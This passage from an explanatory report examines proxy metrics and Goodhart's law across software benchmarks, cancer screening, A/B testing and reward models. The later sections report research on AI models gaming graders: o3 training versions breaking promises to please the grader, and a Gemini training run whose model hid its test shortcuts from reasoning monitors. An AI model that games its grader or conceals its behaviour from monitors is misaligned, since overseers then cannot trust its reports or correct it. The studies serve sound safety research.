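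After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their solutions than when automated tests did. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem, a fault the tests should have caught.

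Many tests were written to check one particular fix, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that they can also reject other valid solutions. METR looked for such cases and found one among 27 problems, so this error was much rarer in its sample than the opposite error.

A rejected solution may still be useful. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests on 38% of 18 programming tasks, yet none of the 15 solutions that METR reviewed was ready to merge. The four of these that had passed did not include adequate tests, and most also had poor documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one of the four, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks took their original programmers. This is a rough guess based on four cases, but it suggests that the solutions that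 passed the tests were real progress, though unfinished.

The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers revise their work after a reviewer comments. The newest model in the 2026 comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models are much better. METR does not consider the gap a fixed limit on what models can do. The result does suggest that a model scoring 60% on a benchmark would not necessarily solve 60% of real problems unaided.

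Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured developers' output at several stages, from writing code to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, which are saved sets of changes, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for use, rose by 30%.

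Developers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so just as a busy project began, which would make the tools look more effective than they were. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and found no sign that adopters were already becoming more active than their matches, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The data also miss most software that companies write for their own use. But a bias that inflated every figure would not easily explain why the effect shrinks so much between writing code and releasing it.

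Their explanation is that people still have to review code, decide what to build and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a simple one-step version of their model, where code and human review start out equally important, doubling the amount of code without adding review raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%. By this reasoning, a firm whose reviewers are already overloaded would gain more from faster review than from a better code generator.

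A new app benefits no one until people use it. Demirer and colleagues examined four software marketplaces. Since mid-2025, releases of new apps have increased in Apple's App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these or in the fourth marketplace, SourceForge. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may be taking time to find an audience, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

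### Measuring further down the chain

These studies show that an accurate model does not guarantee better results by itself, but they are too few and too varied for us to estimate how often accurate models fail. Prediction is more likely to help where the later steps already work. In breast cancer screening, for example, a suspicious scan leads to further tests, and hospitals have effective treatments for the cancers they find.

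In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every scan in the group without AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested a screening procedure that used the model, rather than the model alone.

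Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, so an effective screening programme should have fewer of them.

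The AI group had 82 interval cancers, compared with 93 in the other group, or 12% fewer per woman screened. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference was not statistically significant. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction. According to the sample-size formula for A/B tests, confirming a difference this small would take more than half a million women in each group, over ten times as many as took part.

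The detection rate can rise even if the number of interval cancers does not fall, because the rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. According to the raw counts, which ecancer also gives, radiologists found 338 cancers at screening with AI and 262 without it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its detection rate would still have been 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement in the detection rate would therefore have appeared even if AI had not prevented any interval cancers.

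AI helped radiologists find 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Chance accounts for some of that difference. Many of the other extra cancers were probably growing slowly enough that the next screening would have caught them, and finding those earlier may still make treatment easier. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Two years of follow-up is too short to show how much each of these contributed, and comparing deaths from breast cancer, which screening exists to prevent, would take even longer.

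The researchers designed the trial to test only whether AI could do some of the work without making screening much worse. They had decided in advance to accept the new method if the results ruled out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more, which they did. In an earlier analysis, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. For a screening programme short of radiologists, this is a good reason to adopt the system even if the 12% difference turns out to be due to chance.

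## What happens to a proxy when it is optimised

When a team chooses or trains models to raise a proxy, the proxy may stop tracking the outcome. This is Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated in 1975 in a paper on British monetary policy. The problem is different from that of a warning nobody acts on, which does no good but stays accurate.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

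- Selection on noise: the highest scores are partly luck, so choosing by score also selects for luck.
- Extreme values: the proxy tracked the goal over the range that people had observed, but optimisation pushes it beyond that range, where the old relation fails.
- Causal error: an action raises the proxy without affecting the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' marks teaches them nothing, and Spotify's imaginary team got more likes without keeping more listeners.
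- Gaming: somebody with different aims learns what the measure is and exploits it. In a story from colonial India, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart. Several often occur together, but they need different remedies. For example, better measurement reduces noise, but it would not have stopped people from breeding cobras for the bounty.

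### Selection on noise

Suppose a team has 100 versions of a recommender and wants the one with the highest true value, meaning the one that would do most for retention. It can see only a proxy:

proxy score = true value + noise

Suppose a proxy score is the sum of the true value and independent noise, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one version scores 3, the true value and the noise contribute equally to that score on average, because they have the same distribution. The expected true value is 1.5, half the proxy score.

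Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for means of zero is

expected true value = proxy score × variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise)

If the noise had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the score would be real.

The team then picks the version with the highest score. Variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Half of that is true value, which comes to 1.77. A team that could see true values would pick a version with an expected true value of 2.51.

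The team has still done much better than picking at random, and searching harder would help. With 10,000 versions, the winner would have an expected true value of 2.72, but its expected score would be 5.45, so the gap between the two would also grow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a statistician who knows how noisy the scores are can shrink them to match. Shrinking all the scores by half corrects the forecast but leaves the same version on top. To choose better, the team needs a better measure. Averaging two scores with independent noise for each of the 100 versions would raise the winner's expected true value to 2.05.

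### Rare, very large errors

In this example, a very high score is good evidence of a high true value because the true value and the noise both follow a bell curve. If a version scores 6, the true value and the noise might both be 3, or the true value might be 0 and the noise 6. The even split is about 8,000 times as likely, because a single value of 6 is so rare under a bell curve.

Many real errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. For example, an automated program might click on one video thousands of times. An extremely high score is then most likely due to a very large error, and the version that received it is probably about average.

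For example, suppose a proxy measures the true value exactly for 999 versions in 1,000, but a bug adds a huge random amount to the score of the other one. The table compares the winner's expected true value under this proxy and under the bell-curve noise.

| Number of versions | Best true value available | Winner's true value, bell-curve noise | Winner's true value, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
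| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The proxy with the bug is the better of the two when the search covers 100 versions, but it is worthless at 10,000, because the search almost certainly finds a version with the bug and picks it. Checking the proxy beforehand on a random sample of 100 versions might not help much, since nine times out of ten the sample would contain no version with the bug.

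*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) finds that bell-curve noise in the proxy produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the noise follows a power law with a heavier tail than that of the true value, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. In this simple model, the true value of the top-scoring option falls back to average but no lower. Optimisation does active harm only if raising the proxy damages something else.

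### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of harm using the example of a recommender whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four amounts. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the amounts cannot add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only revenue and quality.

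Suppose the site starts with a feed that is diverse and pleasant but earns little, and the optimiser takes equally from diversity and well-being:

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, giving up a little diversity raises revenue by about seven times as much, so optimising the proxy is a good idea. By the midpoint, the gain in revenue equals the loss of diversity. After that, the loss outweighs the gain, but the proxy keeps rising because it doesn't count the loss.

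In this example the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit:

- people value every attribute, and more of each is always better;
- resources are limited, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable;
- at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains;
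- the system optimises one fixed proxy as far as it can.

Under these conditions, optimising a proxy that omits even one attribute eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, however well the designers chose the other attributes.

Real products only partly meet the theorem's conditions, because users leave a site that gets bad enough and companies change their metrics. The theorem also does not show how soon the harm begins, and in the example most of the rise in the proxy was beneficial. The theorem is a good argument against optimising one metric indefinitely, but a weak one against using proxies at all.

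One remedy is to stop the system from changing the attributes its proxy omits. Another is to update the proxy regularly so that it contains the attributes that currently matter most, and to stop optimising when no choice of attributes would help. Both require some knowledge of the omitted attributes, which designers often leave out because they can't measure them. A rough check may be enough, though. In Zinkevich's story, the launch meeting rejected Alice's model because someone had looked at daily active users, which the model did not optimise.

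### Reward models pushed too far

Researchers have measured the rise and fall of true value most carefully in language models. Developers optimise these models to score highly on a preference model, or reward model. Gao and colleagues studied how far this optimisation could go before the answers got worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (internal numbers) instead. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of the results. The smaller models were the proxies, and the large model's score counted as the true value.

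They optimised against each proxy in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as the team did when choosing among 100 recommenders. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that its answers get higher proxy scores. With both methods, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

The researchers described both curves in terms of the distance d between the optimised and the original model. This is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. For best-of-n the divergence is ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n, so choosing from 100 answers gives a d of 1.9. The formulas are

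best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the answers improve at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy becomes inaccurate. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If the peak came at 150 answers, losing the whole gain would take about 26 million answers, if the formula holds that far, and few people would ever generate so many. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from where the last one ended and the model can keep moving away from the original.

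Normally distributed noise in the proxy would only make the true score rise more slowly than the proxy, so it can't explain why the true score falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extreme values. For example, if longer answers were better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may score length itself, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Larger reward models and more training data both improved results. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising movement away from the original model had about the same effect on the true score as stopping optimisation early.

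These experiments date from 2022 and used models from the GPT-3 series, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The experiments also leave out errors in human judgement, because they treated the large reward model as always right. Real people approve of some answers that don't help them, as in the GPT-4o episode.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods also over-optimise, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, so length was probably not the only feature the models exploited.

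Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They find that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence. More optimisation helps until K reaches about log M, and beyond that it risks making the answers worse. In a test with a reward model of 70 billion parameters in place of people, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

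It implies that more data adds room for optimisation only slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 11%. Aouad and colleagues observe that the whole process behaves much like using noisy comparisons to pick the highest of many draws from a bell curve, which is nearly the problem of the team with 100 recommenders. They also describe a related model with different assumptions, from *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), in which a system that optimises over a large space of outcomes very probably ends in catastrophe.

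### Models that learn to please their grader

Gao and colleagues did not expect their language models to game the reward model deliberately, because the models weren't capable enough. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold for models that were. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for something close to deliberate gaming in versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning.

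A grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for a high score behaves exactly like one that aims to do what the developers intend. To distinguish these two kinds of model, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

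With a version from late in training, the copy broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

The researchers used questions of coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use, to check whether the gap widened simply because later versions had absorbed the documents better. On average over 14 tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with someone else's. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and developers. This is good evidence that the training made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

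However, these versions had received no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend also varied between tests, and all the versions came from a single training run. In a separate experiment, the researchers studied copies of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained with rewards for cheating on tests. Information about what the grader would reward shifted their behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

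If released models behave this way, more test cases won't fix offline evaluation, because a model may do well on every test that looks like grading and behave differently when nobody is scoring it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make such traits more common, so that developers can deal with the cause.

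### Acceptance rate at GitHub

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. Its acceptance rate is the share of displayed suggestions that the programmer accepts, and GitHub had good evidence for using this measure. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) matched 2,047 survey responses to records of the respondents' Copilot usage. Of the measures they compared, acceptance rate best predicted how productive users felt. It was a better predictor than the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes.

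Acceptance rate had a correlation of only 0.24 with perceived productivity, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. But *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, a later version of the study, found a positive correlation at every level of programming experience. It also suggests that survival in the code predicted perceived productivity less well because a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the programmer rewrites it.

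This finding compares different users of the same product, so engineers cannot use it to predict what will happen if they set out to raise the acceptance rate. Surrogates can fail for the same reason once teams target them. Suppose Copilot displays 100 suggestions of 40 characters each and a programmer accepts 27, totalling 1,080 characters. If it instead displays 30 easy suggestions of 10 characters each and the programmer accepts 15, the acceptance rate rises from 27% to 50%, but the accepted text falls to 150 characters.

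GitHub originally optimised Copilot for acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions, and that developers said it did not reflect what they needed. In 2025 GitHub therefore began to optimise for other measures as well, including accepted and retained characters, which count how much suggested code stays in the file. With its new model, accepted and retained characters rose by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

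The new model was also faster and trained differently, so these figures do not isolate the effect of changing the metric, or measure whether programmers finished more work. Counting characters also has the opposite weakness, because it favours long suggestions. An early version that GitHub trained by reinforcement learning produced overlong suggestions padded with comments until the engineers penalised unnecessary comments. The company now tracks several measures at once, which makes it harder for a model to improve one at the expense of the rest.

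### A penalty that hid the evidence

Developers often use the reasoning that a model writes while it works as a proxy for its behaviour, because this reasoning can reveal shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In one small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this reasoning, so the model could avoid part of the penalty by not mentioning its shortcuts.

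*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion to those features, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse.

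In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them in the other run, though two runs are limited evidence. The run with the penalty was not used for any model that Google released, so it does not show that Google's products leave shortcuts out of their reasoning. The result does give developers a reason to leave a model's reasoning out of the reward if they want to use that reasoning to check its behaviour.

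## Testing short-term metrics against long-term outcomes

Statisticians have worked out when a surrogate can replace a long-term outcome, and companies with large archives of old experiments can use those experiments to check their surrogates.

### When a surrogate is valid

The standard condition for substituting a short-term metric for a long-term outcome comes from medicine, where researchers use measures such as tumour size to judge a drug before they know how long patients will live. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a measure is a valid surrogate if, once its value is known, knowing who received the treatment does not improve predictions of the outcome. If a drug affects survival only by shrinking tumours, patients whose tumours end up the same size should live equally long on average, with or without the drug. If those who took the drug die sooner, perhaps from side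 effects, tumour size is not a valid surrogate.

This is much stricter than requiring a correlation. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) describes how a streaming service could go wrong if a change leads loyal subscribers to watch more while those likely to cancel watch slightly less. Suppose a company tests a new home page on 1,000 subscribers and keeps the old one for another 1,000. Each group has 800 committed subscribers and 200 wavering ones, but the company can't tell which are which.

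| Subscribers | Old page: number | Old page: stay six months | New page: number | New page: stay six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, watch a lot | 400 | 380 | 480 | 456 |
| Committed, watch little | 400 | 380 | 320 | 304 |
| Wavering, watch a lot | 50 | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Wavering, watch little | 150 | 60 | 180 | 72 |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 1,000 | 848 |

With the old page, 93% of people who watch a lot stay, compared with 80% of those who watch little, so watching correlates with staying. The new page raises the number who watch a lot from 450 to 500, but retention falls from 86.0% to 84.8%.

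In this example, watching more doubles a wavering subscriber's chance of staying and makes no difference to a committed one. But the new page increases viewing among committed subscribers, who would have stayed anyway, and reduces it among wavering ones, who become less likely to stay. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

The example violates Prentice's condition because 80% of the people who watch little stay subscribed with the old page, but only 75% do with the new one. If the company knew which subscribers were committed and which were wavering, the condition would hold within each group, since committed subscribers stay at the same rate regardless and wavering ones stay at a rate that depends only on how much they watch. Companies can therefore make a surrogate more believable by accounting for what they knew about users before the experiment, though few logs contain anything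 as useful as commitment. *PROXIMA* (2026) proposes a way to audit an existing proxy that includes looking for groups of users for whom it fails.

### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into one forecast. They need an experiment whose long-term outcome is still unknown, and older records that contain both the short-term measures and the outcome. The older records need not include anyone's exposure to the change. The method has three steps:

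1. In the older records, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and from each person's earlier characteristics.
2. Use the model to predict the outcome for each person in the experiment. This prediction is the person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

If the model is linear, the estimated long-term effect is the sum of the effects on each short-term measure, each multiplied by that measure's weight. Suppose that in past school records each extra point in maths goes with a chance of graduating that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with one that is 0.3 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by five points and reading scores by two, the estimated effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3, or 2.6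 percentage points. Without the model, officials would have to decide how much each score matters.

Using several measures also helps guard against a change that raises only one of them. Athey and colleagues cite a clickbait advertisement, which gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product. An index that includes time spent on the seller's website will give it less credit than clicks alone would. But many short-term measures are noisy versions of the same few things, and a model that uses many of them can fit chance patterns. For such cases, Lal, Imbens and Hull suggest regularised regression, which shrinks the weights on the measures, in *Long-term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026).

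Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside compared 4,405 people in the programme with 1,040 who were not eligible for it. Over nine years, GAIN raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Without using this result, the researchers fitted the index to records of 13,725 people in three other places, then used it to forecast the Riverside effect from early data.

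| Riverside data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| First six quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| First 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After 18 months, the index was close to the nine-year result. Assuming that the effect so far would last gave an estimate almost twice that result, because the early gains faded. After only one quarter, though, the index was much further from the nine-year result than the simple average was.

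This result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme in one county and depends heavily on the method's assumptions. With six quarters of data but without assuming Prentice's condition, Athey and colleagues could only place the effect between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

### How the assumptions fail

The index has three requirements. First, treatment assignment must be random, or as good as random given what the researchers know about each person. Second, Prentice's condition must hold for the short-term measures taken together. Third, the relation between those measures and the outcome must be the same in the older records as in the experiment. An A/B test meets the first requirement. To check the other two, a company would need long-term outcomes from the experiment, and it adopted the index to avoid waiting for those. Athey and colleagues could check in the GAIN data, and they found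 that the third requirement did not hold exactly, although the forecast was good.

In the streaming example, the company would use the index to forecast a 0.7-point gain in retention from the new page, but retention would fall by 1.2 points. In the older records, 93.3% of heavy viewers and 80% of light viewers stay. Half of the subscribers with the new page are heavy viewers, so their average index is 86.7%, compared with 86.0% for the old page.

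The cause is confounding, in which a hidden trait, here commitment, affects both the surrogate and the outcome. Bibaut and colleagues mention free time, which lets people watch more and makes them more likely to keep paying, so the benefit of extra viewing looks larger in user records than it is. The workshop participants whose views Sigerson and colleagues collected expected this bias on most platforms. The paper cites Pandora's long experiment with audio ads, where methods based on non-experimental data often misjudged the long-run effect and sometimes got its sign wrong.

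An effect estimated with a surrogate index can also look more certain than it is. Predicted outcomes vary less from person to person than real ones, so the confidence interval is often much narrower than it would be for the real outcome. The interval accounts for random variation but not for the possibility that the index's assumptions are false.

Permanent changes cause a separate problem. A training course ends, but a company that launches a new home page intends to keep it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* that the usual index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that stops when the experiment does. Suppose a new home page leads each user to make 2 extra visits a month, and each extra visit leads, through habit, to 0.5 extra visits the next month. From the first month's data, the index would forecast 1 extra visit in the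 second month and 0.5 in the third. The true numbers are 3 and 3.5, because the page is still there and adds another 2 visits each month.

Huang and colleagues instead use the experiment to learn how one period's measures lead to the next period's under each version, then repeat that step to forecast beyond the experiment. In the example, the step is to halve last month's extra visits and add two. They tested the method in two long experiments, each with more than a million users, on the Chinese social network WeChat. On average, it had 59.8% less bias than two simpler forecasts, one of which assumed that the effect would stay constant. The method still needs a version of Prentice's condition, that each period's measures capture every effect of earlier exposure on later behaviour.

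### Learning from past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can avoid much of this confounding by comparing the effects of those tests instead of comparing users. For each past test, it estimates how much the change affected the proxy and the long-term outcome, then checks whether tests with larger effects on the proxy also had larger effects on the outcome. Random assignment gives both groups in each test a similar mix of free time and commitment, so these traits no longer explain the relation between the proxy and the outcome.

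Analysts can only estimate a treatment's effects on viewing and retention, and both estimates in a test come from the same users. If the treated group happens to include more enthusiastic users, both estimates will be too high. The errors in the two estimates are therefore correlated.

Suppose a company tests hundreds of changes that do nothing at all, using two metrics with a correlation of 0.6 across users. The estimated effects will also have a correlation of about 0.6. The reason is in a formula from Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. If each test divides n users equally between two versions, then on average

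covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + (4 ÷ n) × covariance across users

When the changes have no effect, only the second term is left. The variance of each metric's estimated effects is likewise 4 ÷ n times its variance across users. A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, so the 4 ÷ n cancels and the correlation stays at 0.6, however many people are in each test. A company can see this in its own data by randomly reassigning users in old tests to the two versions. As Sigerson and colleagues note, the resulting "effects" are meaningless but will appear strongly related.

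The shared error can reverse the sign of the estimated correlation. Users who click more may also buy more, while making a site more like clickbait raises clicks and reduces purchases. Suppose the correlation between clicks and purchases is 0.6 across users but −0.5 between the true effects of changes to the site, and a typical true effect is a hundredth of the standard deviation across users. With 20,000 users in each test, the estimated effects have a correlation of +0.23, and running more tests of that size would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong sign. The correlation is −0.32 with 200,000 users per test and −0.48 with two million.

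Even with a million users per test, analysts at Netflix can overestimate how much a long-term metric rises when a short-term one does. Netflix researchers took 96 comparisons between a new version and a control and plotted the effects on a long-term metric against those on a short-term one. The slope was about 50% steeper when they cut each test to one million users than when they used 15 million.

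One remedy, used in the 2023 paper by Bibaut and colleagues, is to divide each test's users at random into groups, then measure the effect on the proxy in some groups and the effect on the outcome in others. All the groups experienced the same change, but their chance errors are independent and so no longer create a false relation between the two effects.

A company can also subtract the shared error, which is the second term of the formula, because it can estimate the covariance across users very precisely from its whole user base. In the clickbait example with 20,000 users per test, and with both metrics scaled to have a variance of 1 across users, the estimated effects have a covariance of 0.00007. The shared error is 4 ÷ 20,000 × 0.6, or 0.00012. Subtracting it leaves −0.00005, the true covariance. On Netflix's data, this correction typically reduced the bias by about 63%. It needs only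 summary figures from each test, but it assumes that the two metrics are related in the same way among the users of every test.

Both remedies address only noise. Changes may also affect retention in ways that bypass the proxy, for example through the price. The corrected slope then describes only the part of the effect that goes through the proxy, and only if the other effects are unrelated to the proxy effects. The slope also has to apply to the people the next change will influence. In the streaming example, past tests that got wavering subscribers to watch more would show a large benefit, but that benefit would not carry over to a home page that mostly influences committed subscribers.

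Meta has built surrogates this way. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Day and colleagues (2026) trained a regularised model on Meta's past experiments to predict long-run changes in new ones.

### Why the best proxy depends on the size of the test

Once a company has estimated how true effects are related, it still has to choose a proxy. Tripuraneni and colleagues turn their criterion, how closely a proxy's measured effect tracks the true long-term effect, into a formula:

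proxy quality = correlation between true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true proxy effects)

The numerator is higher for proxies that track the outcome well, and the denominator is higher for noisy ones. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy can change with the size of the test. Suppose the true effects on clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with those on the long-term outcome, and the true effects on return visits have a correlation of 0.9. In a test with 100,000 users, the noise variance is 0.2 times the variance of true effects for clicks and 4 times for return visits. The quality of clicks is then 0.5 ÷ √1.2, or 0.46, and that of return visits is 0.9 ÷ √5, or 0.40. With a million users, both noise ratios are a tenth as large, and return visits become the better proxy, with a quality of 0.76 compared with 0.50 for clicks.

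This gives a way to settle the conflict that Zito and colleagues found, in which the most sensitive metrics tended to track the long-term goal least well. The larger the test, the more teams should favour agreement with the goal over sensitivity. Teams can also combine several proxies. Tripuraneni and colleagues show that finding the best weights is mathematically the same as choosing an investment portfolio with the best return for its risk. Two proxies that move together, like two shares in the same industry, should not both get a large weight. They applied this method to 307 past tests of a recommender. The method assumes that the next test resembles the past ones, which is reasonable for one more adjustment to a ranking model but doubtful for a complete redesign.

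Sometimes a company can measure its target metric during the test, but only noisily. Chou recommends deciding by a weighted average of the effects on the proxy and the target, with more weight on the target in larger tests. In the Netflix programme that uses clicks as a proxy for plays, the best weights were 52% on clicks and 48% on plays for a typical test with about five million users in each group. All the weight went on clicks when groups had fewer than about two million users, and about 90% went on plays when they had 25 million. Chou estimates that the weighted average had a higher expected return than either metric alone at every test size in the data.

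Chou's simulations show that when a change has no effect on the target, a team that looks only at the proxy becomes more likely to launch it as the test gets larger. The change may still raise clicks, for example, while doing nothing for plays. A small test could easily miss the rise in clicks, but a large one will almost certainly detect it.

*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses 123 past Netflix tests to compare an existing proxy with a new one. The paper estimates how much the company's north star metric would have gained in total if teams had used each proxy to decide which changes to launch. The new proxy did better, and Netflix adopted it and has since computed it for 257 tests. Analysts can make this kind of comparison without knowing why a proxy works, but they still have to keep shared error from inflating the results.

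### A dispute about removing shared error

Subtracting the shared error gives a better estimate of how two metrics' true effects are related. In *The Noise Is the Signal*, a paper from the online fashion retailer Zalando, Provenzano (2026) argues that the subtraction can still lead a company to choose a worse proxy.

In a simple example, a company compares two candidate proxies, A and B, for its north star metric. A is the better proxy because its true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with those on the north star, compared with 0.8 for B. A is also more closely related to the north star across customers, so the error it shares with the north star adds more to its measured covariance, 1.0 compared with 0.4 for B. Without correction, the measured covariances are therefore 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B. An exact correction reduces them to 1.0 and 0.8. A still ranks first, but its lead is a quarter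 of the size, while the uncertainty from the limited number of tests is unchanged. The company would need 16 times as many tests to rank A first as reliably as it does with the uncorrected figures.

This works only if the candidates with the most shared error also tend to be the best proxies. Provenzano tested that on 262 Zalando experiments and 69 candidate proxies, using split tests to measure, without shared error, how well each candidate tracked the north star metric. The candidates' rankings by shared error and by proxy quality had a correlation of 0.65.

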